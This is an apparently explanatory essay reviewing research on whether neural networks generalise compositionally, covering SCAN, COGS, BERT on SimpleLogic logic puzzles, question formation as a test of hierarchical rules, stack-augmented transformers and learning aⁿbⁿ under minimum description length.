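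The transformer scores highest on every test except localism, where the convolutional network does. The convolutional network beats the LSTM by 15 points on frequent synonyms, but the two score almost the same on systematicity and productivity. The transformer's 98% on one test isn't enough to call it "compositional", because it scores only 50% on another.

Even a single score can mix two abilities. The transformer's answers matched 90% of the time when a word was replaced with a rare synonym, but 84 of those 90 points came from pairs in which both answers were correct. Those pairs don't show whether the transformer had linked the two words or learned each one separately. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked only at pairs with at least one wrong answer, where the transformer's answers matched 34% of the time, the LSTM's 14% and the convolutional network's 9%.

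The localism failures occurred because no string in the training data had more than five letters. A network could solve "reverse echo A B C D E" and still fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer but starts from six letters. The LSTM's accuracy on every function fell to zero once the string had six letters. It apparently had not learned one general "reverse", only ways of reversing strings of the lengths in its training data. The ordinary test can't distinguish a general rule from these length-specific ones because none of its strings is longer than five letters.

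A higher score isn't always better. An ideal learner would eventually memorise the exceptions, as the transformer and convolutional network mostly did once there were enough of them. Localism is also a doubtful standard for natural language. On some accounts, two logically equivalent sentences have the same meaning, but Peter may believe one and not the other, so the meaning of "Peter thinks that..." depends on more than the meaning of its parts. Hupkes and colleagues offer the tests as a way to describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, not as a list of requirements. They also warn against using the table to judge the three architectures, because they didn't search for the best settings.

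In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) adapted four of the tests to compare small neural networks with models built from quantum circuits. The two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity but differed by at least 10% on systematicity.

### Was "jump" a fair test?

In the "jump" split, the training data contain "jump" only alone and every other verb in combination. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, concedes that a learner could reasonably conclude that "jump" doesn't combine like the others. SCAN gives that conclusion some support, because only three other verbs behave like "jump", and "turn" doesn't. "Walk left" means turning and then walking, while "turn left" means only turning. The training data therefore fit more than one rule, as ambiguous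 data do in experiments on grammar learning. Loula and colleagues add that the "jump" test may measure how quickly a network learns a new word more than how well it combines meanings, so they built a test from familiar words.

Patel and colleagues have the best evidence for this objection. They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that behave like "walk", and cut other examples so that the training set didn't grow. "Jump" still appeared only once, by itself, and the test stayed the same. As they added more verbs, both LSTMs and transformers improved to nearly perfect scores. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after training on about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

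They also found that the likely reason was how the network represented "jump". A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and in the original experiment the list for "jump" ended up far from those for the other verbs. Training on more verbs moved it closer, so the network could treat "jump" like the others. The extra verbs helped only if most of them appeared in several combinations.

I find this convincing as a criticism of the 0.08% score. Three verbs are little evidence for a rule about all verbs, and the score reflects that as much as it reflects the network. But the objection doesn't account for every failure. Lake and Baroni had already tried giving the network some evidence that "jump" combines normally. With eight combined "jump" commands in training, their best network for this task reached only 38.3% on the others, and it needed 32 to reach 88.4%. The objection also doesn't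 apply to "around right", where every word was familiar and the LSTM still scored 2.46%.

### Failures that better training repaired

Some of the low scores came from poor choices in training. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, returned to the string-editing task of Hupkes and colleagues. Longer training alone raised a transformer's systematicity score from 72% to 87% and its productivity score from 50% to 65%. They then reused the same weights in every layer and encoded the distance between words instead of their absolute position, which brought the scores to 96% and 85%.

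One striking example is COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The original transformer scored 35% on new kinds of sentences. Its developers had used *early stopping*, which ends training when accuracy or error on a validation set stops improving. Their validation set came from the training distribution, where any reasonable model soon scores nearly 100%, so training ended while the network was still getting better at the new sentences. With early stopping turned off and nothing else changed, the score rose to 65%, and further adjustments raised it to 81%. In the original setup, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5%.

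The good and bad versions scored almost the same on the ordinary validation sets, so a developer relying on those sets would have had no reason to prefer the 81% model to the 35% one. Csordás and colleagues had to use the harder tests to find better settings, and they acknowledge that repeatedly using a test this way risks fitting the model to it. They recommend a separate validation set for each kind of generalisation.

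On SCAN's original length split, their best transformers scored 20%, but one version scored 100% when the boundary between training and test lengths moved from 22 actions to 26. About 80% of the commands in the original length test involve combinations missing from training, so the improved networks could handle extra length but still struggled with new combinations.

According to *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), several methods designed for these problems had solved both "jump" and "around right" by then, though both remained hard for conventional networks. A method that solves one may still fail the other. The architecture in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did well on new verbs but failed on "around right". Patel and colleagues point out that some methods succeed by adding generated examples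 that combine "jump" with other words to the training data, which removes the gap the test was meant to probe. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods now score almost perfectly on SCAN and COGS, but that they need extra generated data or drastic changes of architecture that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale.

A fix tailored to SCAN may also be of little use on other tasks. Chaabouni and colleagues tried several changes that raised a transformer's "jump" score, the best from 3.4% to 43.0%. Most of these changes made it slightly worse at translating German into English. The best one did not, and it improved translation from Nepali and Sinhala, where data were scarce, raising scores by 3.6% to 13.1% relative to the unmodified transformer's.

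### Large language models

The original "jump" test doesn't work for a large language model, because it depends on knowing everything the network has seen. A model trained on much of the internet has seen "jump twice" many times, and may well have seen SCAN, which has been public since 2018. A perfect score from a 2026 model would show that it can translate the commands, but wouldn't be directly comparable to the 0.08% and 69.2%, which measure how a learner fills a known gap in its training. Hupkes and colleagues chose an artificial task for a similar reason. When a model trained on natural language succeeds, it is hard to rule out memorised material and rough heuristics.

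Newer benchmarks use different material. *CompoST* (2025), for example, tests whether large language models can interpret questions about a database by combining parts they already know. Its review of earlier work finds that models, even large transformers, consistently struggle with new combinations, but the evidence includes models such as BERT, which are tiny by current standards. Duneau likewise writes that language models have historically struggled with this kind of reasoning, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. Neither assessment establishes how well the models of late 2026 would do.

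A small experiment by Patel and colleagues gives some reason for optimism about new words. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then trained it further on the original SCAN data, in which "jump" appears only by itself. The network did very badly on the "jump" test when they let all its weights change, but almost perfectly when they froze the main layers and let only the word representations and the output layer adjust. A language model that reads an invented verb in a prompt is more like the frozen network than the retrained one, because reading a prompt doesn't change its weights, so it keeps what it has learned about thousands of other verbs. However, results from a model with a few layers and a tiny artificial language are weak evidence about what a large model will do.

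## Logic puzzles: near-perfect accuracy that depends on how the questions were sampled

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on short logic puzzles. Unlike the SCAN experiments, which kept certain commands out of training, they used programs that by their account could generate every possible puzzle. BERT got at least 95% of new puzzles right at every level of difficulty. When a different program generated the puzzles, BERT's accuracy at some levels fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

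### SimpleLogic

Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, and asks whether another statement about her is true. Here is a small one:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tidy.
- If-then rules: If kind, then calm. If kind and tidy, then proud. If calm and proud, then wise. If wise and rude, then lonely.
- Question: Is Alice wise?

A method called *forward chaining* solves any puzzle of this type. It goes through the if-then rules and, whenever the known facts include all of a rule's conditions, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. It repeats this until the statement in question appears or a pass adds nothing new. In this puzzle, the first pass adds "calm" and "proud" and the second adds "wise", so the answer is True. The answer to "Is Alice lonely?" would be False, because nothing establishes that she is rude, and SimpleLogic treats a statement as false if it doesn't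 follow from the facts and rules.

A puzzle's *depth* is the number of steps its shortest proof needs, which is two for "wise". For a False answer, it is roughly how far the search must go before every possible proof has failed. SimpleLogic puzzles have depths from 0 to 6 and use 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with up to four if-then rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. The wording follows a fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter, so a solver needs no knowledge of the world. In *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Van den Broeck (2024), who co-wrote the paper, estimates that there are about 10^360 possible puzzles.

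### A BERT that solves every puzzle

BERT might have failed because it was too small to represent the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by choosing weights by hand. They proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic puzzle of depth n − 2 or less. Their construction works like this:

1. The first layer turns each if-then rule into a list of numbers that identifies three conditions and a conclusion and records whether each is known to be true. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, the layer fills the gaps with dummies that are always true.
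2. In the next layer, each condition looks up whether a fact or another rule has already established it. (Transformers pass information between parts of a text in this way, through a mechanism called attention.) The result is between 0.8 and 1 if something has, and between 0 and 0.2 if not.
3. The same layer adds the three results to get s, and computes 10·[ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)], where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 2.2 and it gives 0. The conclusion therefore becomes true exactly when all the conditions are.
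4. Each further layer repeats steps 2 and 3, and the last one also reads off the answer.

Each layer after the first thus does one pass of forward chaining. The standard BERT has 12 layers and can do ten steps, while SimpleLogic problems need at most six. Zhang and colleagues built this network in code, and it scored 100%. So some set of weights implements the intended rule, and the open question was whether training would produce it.

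### Two ways of drawing puzzles

If every possible puzzle were equally likely to be chosen for training, over 99.99% of the sample would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 if-then rules, because there are vastly more long puzzles than short ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that cover a range of sizes.

*Rule-priority* sampling first picks how many adjectives, facts and if-then rules to use. It fills these in at random, picks a question at random, and finds the answer by forward chaining.

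*Label-priority* sampling sets the answers first. It randomly assigns true or false to each adjective that could describe Alice, then draws facts and if-then rules consistent with those assignments. For example, if "kind" is true and "rude" is false, it excludes the rule "if kind, then rude".

The two samplers produce puzzles with different frequencies, but the correct answer to a given puzzle is the same under either. Zhang and colleagues drew several hundred thousand puzzles from each sampler, with equal numbers at each depth. They trained one BERT model on each set and a third on a mixture of the two. They tested the third on puzzles from the label-priority sampler, which they had altered slightly so that its puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs.

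| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
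| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 65.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

All three models do well on puzzles from the samplers used in their training and much worse on those from other samplers. Training on both samplers did not solve the problem, because a small change to one of them brought the failure back.

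The label-priority model's accuracy on rule-priority puzzles rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, but this may not be a real recovery, because the share of False answers also rises with depth. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers*, and about 65% of the answers in their rule-priority test are True at depth 2, but only 24% are at depth 6. With those proportions, always answering "True" at depth 2 would score 65% and always answering "False" at depth 6 would score 76%, both higher than BERT's accuracy at those depths.

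Enström and colleagues found the same overall pattern. Their rule-priority model averaged 98.5% on its own test but 84.7% on label-priority puzzles, and their label-priority model averaged 98.6% on its own test but 75.0% on rule-priority puzzles. But some individual figures differed a lot from the original ones. At depth 1, their label-priority model got 92.5% of the rule-priority puzzles right, compared with 66.9% for the original model. They used the original settings and random seeds, and attributed such differences to factors such as hardware. In the published version of the original paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that T5, another transformer from Google, failed in much the same way as BERT.

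### Counting the if-then rules

Suppose we add "if tidy, then rude" to the puzzle about Alice. Now she is rude as well as wise, so "lonely" becomes provable. But no added rule could make "wise" unprovable, since the old proof would still work. Extra if-then rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, a property logicians call *monotonicity*. Puzzles with many such rules therefore tend to have the answer True.

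In the rule-priority data, the answer is True for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 if-then rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80. Puzzles with more facts also tend to have the answer True, while those whose rules have more conditions tend to have the answer False, because such rules are harder to trigger. A program could therefore beat chance by counting rules, facts and conditions, without working through any proof.

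The shortcut in these puzzles comes from logic itself, not from where someone placed the shapes, as in the star-and-moon images. Producing puzzles without it would take deliberate effort. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency under both samplers and under uniform sampling, but its exact form varies with the sampling method. A model that has learned a counting shortcut from one sampler's puzzles can therefore go wrong on another's.

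### Removing the cue

To test whether BERT was using this cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-priority data. For each number of if-then rules up to 80, half the puzzles were True and half were False. Here are the results at depth 6:

| Training puzzles | Rule-priority test | Balanced test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
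| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The original model lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. The model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points, although its training had mostly removed the rule count as a cue, so balanced puzzles are probably a little harder. That could account for about a third of the original model's drop, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that only its use of the rule count can explain the drop. Better evidence that the model used this cue is that balancing the training data raised accuracy on label-priority puzzles by nearly 11 points, though only to 68.1%.

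Balancing was also expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are True, then only 1 − p are False, and half of the balanced set must be False. The sampler must therefore generate at least

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles as the balanced set will contain. Among puzzles with 15 facts, about 91% are True, and k is about 5.5. If the if-then rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% are True and k is 20. Adding the condition that there are exactly 58 rules raises these figures to 99.1% and 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues together is computationally infeasible.

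Generating 55.6 times the data would be feasible. Generating ten times the data took 20 hours on a 40-core computer, so this would take about 111 hours. But 55.6 is a minimum for one combination of three cues, and each added cue multiplies the amount of data needed. Nobody can list all the cues either, as some may be too complicated for a person to think of.

*RobustLR* (2022), a later set of logic puzzles, offers an alternative to generating puzzles and discarding most of them. It includes negation, which lets its designers control exactly how many True and False questions go with each set of facts and if-then rules. If each set has equal numbers of both, no property of the set alone can predict the answer, including the number of rules and any combination of properties nobody has thought of. Balancing the answers doesn't remove cues that connect the question to the set, such as how many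 if-then rules have the statement in question as their conclusion.

### Did BERT learn part of the procedure?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". They argue that a model that followed the intended rule would do equally well on questions from either sampler, because the correct answers don't depend on the sampler. This shows that BERT hadn't learned the intended rule exactly. Their further conclusion, that it had learned statistical cues instead of a reasoning procedure, is harder to establish. BERT might carry out the first two or three steps of forward chaining properly and rely on statistical cues after that.

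The rule-priority model's results on shallow puzzles support this reading. It solved 99.3% of label-priority puzzles at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, and it could hardly have scored that well on an unfamiliar sampler by counting if-then rules. It scored slightly below 100% even on shallow puzzles from its own sampler. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on cues, but a slightly unreliable procedure would also make occasional errors.

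The errors that Enström and colleagues recorded are more informative. They trained BART, a transformer similar in size to BERT, to write out a whole proof before giving its answer. After training on label-priority puzzles, it almost never answered True to an unprovable statement in the rule-priority test. It recognised every provable statement up to depth 1, but only 74% at depth 2, 35% at depth 3 and 3% at depth 6. A program that searched for a step or two and answered False if it found no proof would behave roughly like this. Enström and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned to answer False on deep puzzles, because the answer is more often False there. But the model would then have to detect that a puzzle is deep, and unless some surface feature reveals this, detecting it takes much of the work of solving the puzzle.

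The BART model trained on rule-priority puzzles made the opposite mistake. On the label-priority test, it wrongly answered True to 21.8% of all questions and wrongly answered False to only 3.0%. This pattern could arise if the model treats a large number of if-then rules as a sign of True, but not if it answers True only when it has found a proof.

The most plausible reading is that models do some real chaining on shallow puzzles and rely more on cues as the proofs get longer, in proportions that seem to vary between models. One could test this by adding irrelevant if-then rules to puzzles that a model already solves and checking whether its answers shift towards True. A model that carries out even a shallow version of the procedure should be unaffected.

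### Training away a correct solution

In *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, Van den Broeck (2023) discussed a transformer that started from weights that solved a logic problem exactly. As György and colleagues recount, further training on examples of that problem could destroy the exactness. All the examples had correct answers, so bad data can't be the reason. In his 2024 slides, Van den Broeck writes that "we don't understand what is going on".

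György and colleagues suspect that the cause is the *loss*, the number that training minimizes. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. At p = 0.99 the loss is still about 0.01, so training keeps adjusting the weights to increase the model's confidence even when it already gets everything right. An adjustment that helps on the training examples can introduce an error elsewhere. If the loss counted wrong answers instead, it would already be zero for such a model, and training would leave the weights unchanged.

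György and colleagues illustrate this with the task of comparing two binary numbers. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy eventually converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which gets some comparisons wrong unless the training examples are very numerous or carefully chosen. They expect something similar in transformers that learn logic, but this remains an analogy.

Building the helpful structure into the network may be safer than putting it in the starting weights. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) restricted which parts of the input a transformer could attend to, which was often enough for near-perfect results on kinds of Boolean (true-or-false) problems missing from its training. They could encode a similar bias in the starting weights, but only the built-in restriction was sure to survive training. The restriction has to suit the task, so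 the designer must already know something about the intended rule.

### Writing out the steps

BERT has to answer in a single pass through its layers. People usually solve such a puzzle one step at a time, and later researchers trained networks to do the same.

Training on whole proofs was not enough. The BART models that wrote a proof before answering averaged between 75% and 81% on data from the sampler they had not trained on, about as bad as BERT. Enström and colleagues then trained the network to name only the next if-then rule to apply. A conventional program applied that rule, updated the facts and ran the network again. This system averaged at least 99.8% on every test, whichever sampler had supplied the training data, and it never fell below 99% at any depth.

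BART's remaining mistakes came from its earlier training on ordinary English. It sometimes replaced a word with a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless". This is harmless in most writing but an error in SimpleLogic, where the two words are unrelated.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the whole-proof models, because splitting the proofs into steps produced nearly four million training examples and the conventional program kept track of the facts. György and colleagues used no such program. They trained a transformer on rule-priority puzzles to write out each step of forward chaining, including the updated list of facts. On 2,048 new puzzles from each sampler, its accuracy was 100% for rule-priority and 99.9% for label-priority. The same kind of network did much worse on both when it had to answer without writing out the steps. These puzzles were somewhat smaller than the originals,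 with at most 20 adjectives and 40 if-then rules.

A score of 99.9% means about two errors, so the network still had not learned the intended rule exactly, but the large gap between the samplers had disappeared. György and colleagues attribute this to the network learning one step and repeating it, rather than having to encode six steps in its weights. Van den Broeck doubted that larger transformers would close the gap, since they already scored about 99% on their own tests and so had few errors left to learn from. Writing out the steps, by contrast, changes the task. Current language models usually write out their reasoning on problems like these, so BERT's 57.3% is a poor guide to how they would do.

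A network may not even need worked examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer rewarded only for its final answer learned to follow a chain of links to its end. It trained on problems that needed at most four steps, then solved every test problem, including some that needed eleven, by following the chain one link at a time. This result requires training data that gives enough weight to problems that need only a few steps.

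## What decides which rule a network learns

BERT could represent the intended rule for logic puzzles, but training produced something else. To find out what decides which rule a network learns, researchers need a task with two known rules and training data that fit both. Turning English statements into questions is one such task, and linguists have argued about it since the 1970s.

### Two rules for forming a question

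To turn "My walrus can giggle" into the question "Can my walrus giggle?", we move "can", which is an auxiliary verb like "will", "does" or "has". One possible rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Linguists call this rule linear because it depends only on word order. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. They call this rule hierarchical because it depends on how the words group into phrases. English speakers follow the hierarchical rule.

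The two rules agree on most sentences. They differ when a relative clause modifies the subject and brings its own auxiliary with it:

| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | My walrus that will eat can giggle. |
| Move the main clause's auxiliary | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? |

The rules give the same result when a relative clause modifies the object, because the main clause's auxiliary still comes first. In "The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep", that auxiliary is "can".

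Noam Chomsky argued that children may never hear a question that distinguishes the two rules, yet they reliably learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that people are born with a constraint that rules out linear grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Neural networks have no such constraint, so researchers can give them equally ambiguous data and see which rule they learn.

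McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 networks on a fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether to copy it or turn it into a question. Statements with a relative clause on the subject, like the one about the walrus, appeared only in the copying examples, so the networks were never trained to turn them into questions.

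The team used three types of recurrent network: a simple one, the LSTM, and the GRU, a slightly simpler relative of the LSTM. They used each type with and without attention to the individual input words, which made six architectures. They trained each architecture on two versions of the language, with 100 random seeds per version.

On the ordinary held-out test, five of the six architectures produced exactly the right sentence more than 94% of the time. The sixth, the simple network without attention, scored 0.1%, mainly because it kept swapping words for others of the same type. When the team ignored those swaps, the network scored 81%.

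The GRU scored 97.5% on this test with attention and 98.3% without. On the withheld questions, the GRU with attention usually began with the main clause's auxiliary, while the one without attention began with the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most LSTMs also began with the first auxiliary, but one LSTM with attention chose the main clause's auxiliary almost every time. It differed from the other LSTMs with attention only in its random seed.

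### Why the first word is not the whole rule

For these results, McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because that word shows which rule a network followed, provided that the two auxiliaries in the sentence are different. Even the best architecture got only about 13% of the withheld questions completely right, because the networks often dropped, repeated or confused words, but these errors aren't evidence for either rule.

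This was a sensible choice, but it tests only half of the rule, because forming the question means both putting an auxiliary at the front and deleting it from its old place. The team analysed both steps for the GRUs with attention. These networks put the second auxiliary at the front in about 48% of all their outputs, as the hierarchical rule requires, but they also deleted it from the right place in only 3%.

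In another 21%, the network deleted nothing and wrote questions like "could his newt who can giggle could swim". Children learning English often make this mistake, and it is compatible with the hierarchical rule. In a further 24%, the network moved the second auxiliary to the front but deleted the first, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama never observed this error in their 1987 study of children's questions. A network that makes it is following neither of the two rules, because it moves the right auxiliary to the front but uses word order to choose which one to delete.

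### Data

The second version of the language gave the networks an extra hint because its auxiliaries, "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", have to agree with their subjects. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", for example, the second auxiliary agrees with "walruses" rather than the nearer noun, "newt". All six architectures chose the main clause's auxiliary more often when trained on this version, although the question examples still fitted both rules.

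Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, looked for the part of the data that matters most. They trained transformers on the same task and changed only the copying examples. One training set had no copying examples. In another, the copying examples were all *right-branching* sentences, in which any relative clause comes at the end. In the third, they were all *centre-embedded* sentences, in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". They used 50 random seeds for each set.

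Every model scored 100% on the ordinary test. The models from all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule when trained without centre-embedded sentences, but models trained with these sentences strongly favoured it.

Copying a sentence takes no grammar, but these transformers learned by predicting every next word, including the words of the original statement. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary comes soon after its subject, so a network can predict its form from nearby words. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the two, so the network has to track which noun goes with which verb. Qin and colleagues argue that grouping words into phrases is the more efficient way to do this. A network that does so can use the same grouping to find the main clause's auxiliary.

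A similar effect appears in *tense inflection*, where the network puts a past-tense sentence into the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles", because the subject is "zebra". A network that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun writes "smile". In the training sentences, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so either rule worked. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching probe sentences like this one. At 50%, most seeds did well on both right-branching and centre-embedded probes.

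Mixing the two kinds of copying sentence made the outcome of question formation harder to predict. In some runs, accuracy on the separating questions swung up and down throughout training, while accuracy on the ordinary test stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by the average change between checkpoints 2,000 training steps apart:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where Acc_t is the accuracy on the separating questions at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. The runs with little swing all ended at either 100% or 0%. With some mixtures, stable runs on the same data ended at both extremes, and only the seed differed. An average over seeds can be misleading in such a case. If half the models score 100% and half score 0%, the average of 50% describes none of them.

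This all-or-nothing pattern had one exception, which appeared when Qin and colleagues varied the number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded copying examples. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the models committed to neither rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failed on others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copying examples were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% led the models to commit to the linear rule instead. Variety therefore made the models more likely to learn a general rule, and the dominant type of sentence determined which one.

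If designers know which questions separate the two rules, the most direct fix is to put some of them in the training data. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) added 10,000 such questions to 100,000 ambiguous examples. Their transformers learned to choose the right auxiliary every time within a few thousand steps.

### Architecture

A learner's inductive bias can come from its architecture or its training procedure. The two GRUs show that adding one component can reverse this bias. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) tried a component designed to help with nested phrases.

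A *stack* is a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. A program reading "My walrus that will eat can giggle" could store "my walrus" when the relative clause begins and retrieve it when the clause ends, to connect it with "can". DuSell and Cotterell built stacks that a network can learn to use through ordinary training. Their simpler version blends the results of storing, retrieving and doing nothing. Their *nondeterministic* version tracks many possible sequences of these operations, so the network doesn't have to commit early to one way of grouping the words.

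Every network had about 200,000 adjustable numbers, so the differences don't come from size. None received information about the correct grouping. The table shows results for question formation, averaged over five runs. The last three columns cover the separating questions, and each gives the average probability that the network produces the output described.

| Transformer | Ordinary test | Whole question, hierarchical rule | Whole question, linear rule | First word, hierarchical rule |
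|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 99.9% | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| One simple stack | 99.9% | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 99.9% | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 99.5% | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% |

The nondeterministic stack raised the share of fully correct questions from almost zero to about a third. This is only a rough estimate because results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The improvement did not show up on the ordinary test.

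The plain transformer's results again show the risk of scoring only one word. When only the first word is scored, it favours the hierarchical rule, but it is far more likely to produce a whole question that follows the linear rule. The ranking of the stack networks also depends on the measure. Two nondeterministic stacks do better than one on first words and worse on whole questions.

Stacks helped less with tense. In a version of that task with "do" and "does", one nondeterministic stack raised agreement with the true subject from 14.5% to 47.6%, but the network still made the verb agree with the most recent noun slightly more often (52.3%). The researchers don't regard stacks as a complete solution and expect them, like other learners, to be sensitive to the training data.

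### What the network has to predict

Ahuja and colleagues trained similar transformers on the same sentences but varied the *objective*, meaning what the loss measures. In *language modelling*, the network had to predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question. In *sequence-to-sequence* training, it read the statement and predicted only the question. Another objective was to name only the auxiliary that should come first. They tested five objectives in all, on five grammar tasks.

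Nearly every combination scored close to 100% on the ordinary test, but only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. It averaged about 75% on the first word of the separating questions, and some of its five seeds reached 100%. The researchers also varied the size and shape of the networks trained with the other objectives, but the best average was 60%.

This fits the explanation for centre-embedded sentences. Knowing which noun goes with which verb helps a network predict the statement, but the network does not need that knowledge if it only has to name an auxiliary. Networks can also learn to choose the main clause's auxiliary without language modelling, as the GRUs with attention in the 2018 experiment did through sequence-to-sequence training.

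Training length also matters. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained by language modelling reached 100% on the ordinary test long before they did well on the separating questions. Shikhar Murty and colleagues had reported the same delay in 2023. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore get a model that follows the linear rule. Early stopping spoiled the original COGS results in a similar way.

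### Counting a's and b's

Even with a suitable architecture and a good deal of training, a network that has learned the wrong rule can score as well on the training objective as one that has learned the right rule. A clear example uses the artificial language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is determined.

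In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it solves this task for every n. One memory cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero.

They then trained LSTMs of the same size in the usual way, with 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds. The best one, trained on strings with n up to 21, was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. It had developed a counter, but the count drifted slightly.

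Training was very unlikely to correct this in the network, because the data contained almost no strings long enough to expose it. The generating process added another pair of letters with probability 0.7 each time, so the probability of a string with n of 73 or more was 0.7^73, or about five in a trillion. The hand-built network and the best trained one both had a cross-entropy loss of 0.358. Another trained network had a loss of 0.357, slightly better than the correct one, but got only 65% of the predictable symbols right on strings with n up to 1,500.

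Developers often add a penalty to the loss to discourage needlessly complicated solutions. The *L1* penalty adds up the sizes of all the weights, and the *L2* penalty adds up their squares. Both measure simplicity by how small the weights are. The hand-built network uses weights such as 127 to switch some of its parts fully on or off, so both penalties are large for it.

*Minimum description length* (MDL) measures simplicity in a different way. It chooses the hypothesis H, here a network, that minimises

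|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the data D with the help of the network's predictions. A network that is too crude predicts badly and makes the second term large. A network that memorises accidents in the data needs a long description, which makes the first term large.

Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction. In their encoding, 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.371, or 371/1000, takes 41, so 127 is the simpler weight. Under an L1 penalty, 0.371 is simpler, because the penalty for 127 is about 342 times as large.

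The table gives the best score that they found near each network. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty (strength 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty (strength 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

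Only minimum description length (MDL) ranks the correct network first. With L1 or L2 regularization, small changes to the hand-built network could improve its score while making it worse at the task. The researchers explored only a small part of the space of possible weights, though, so they can't rule out a wrong network with a better MDL score.

MDL is also hard to use in training. The usual method adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But the length of a fraction jumps up and down as its value changes, so there is no smooth slope to follow.

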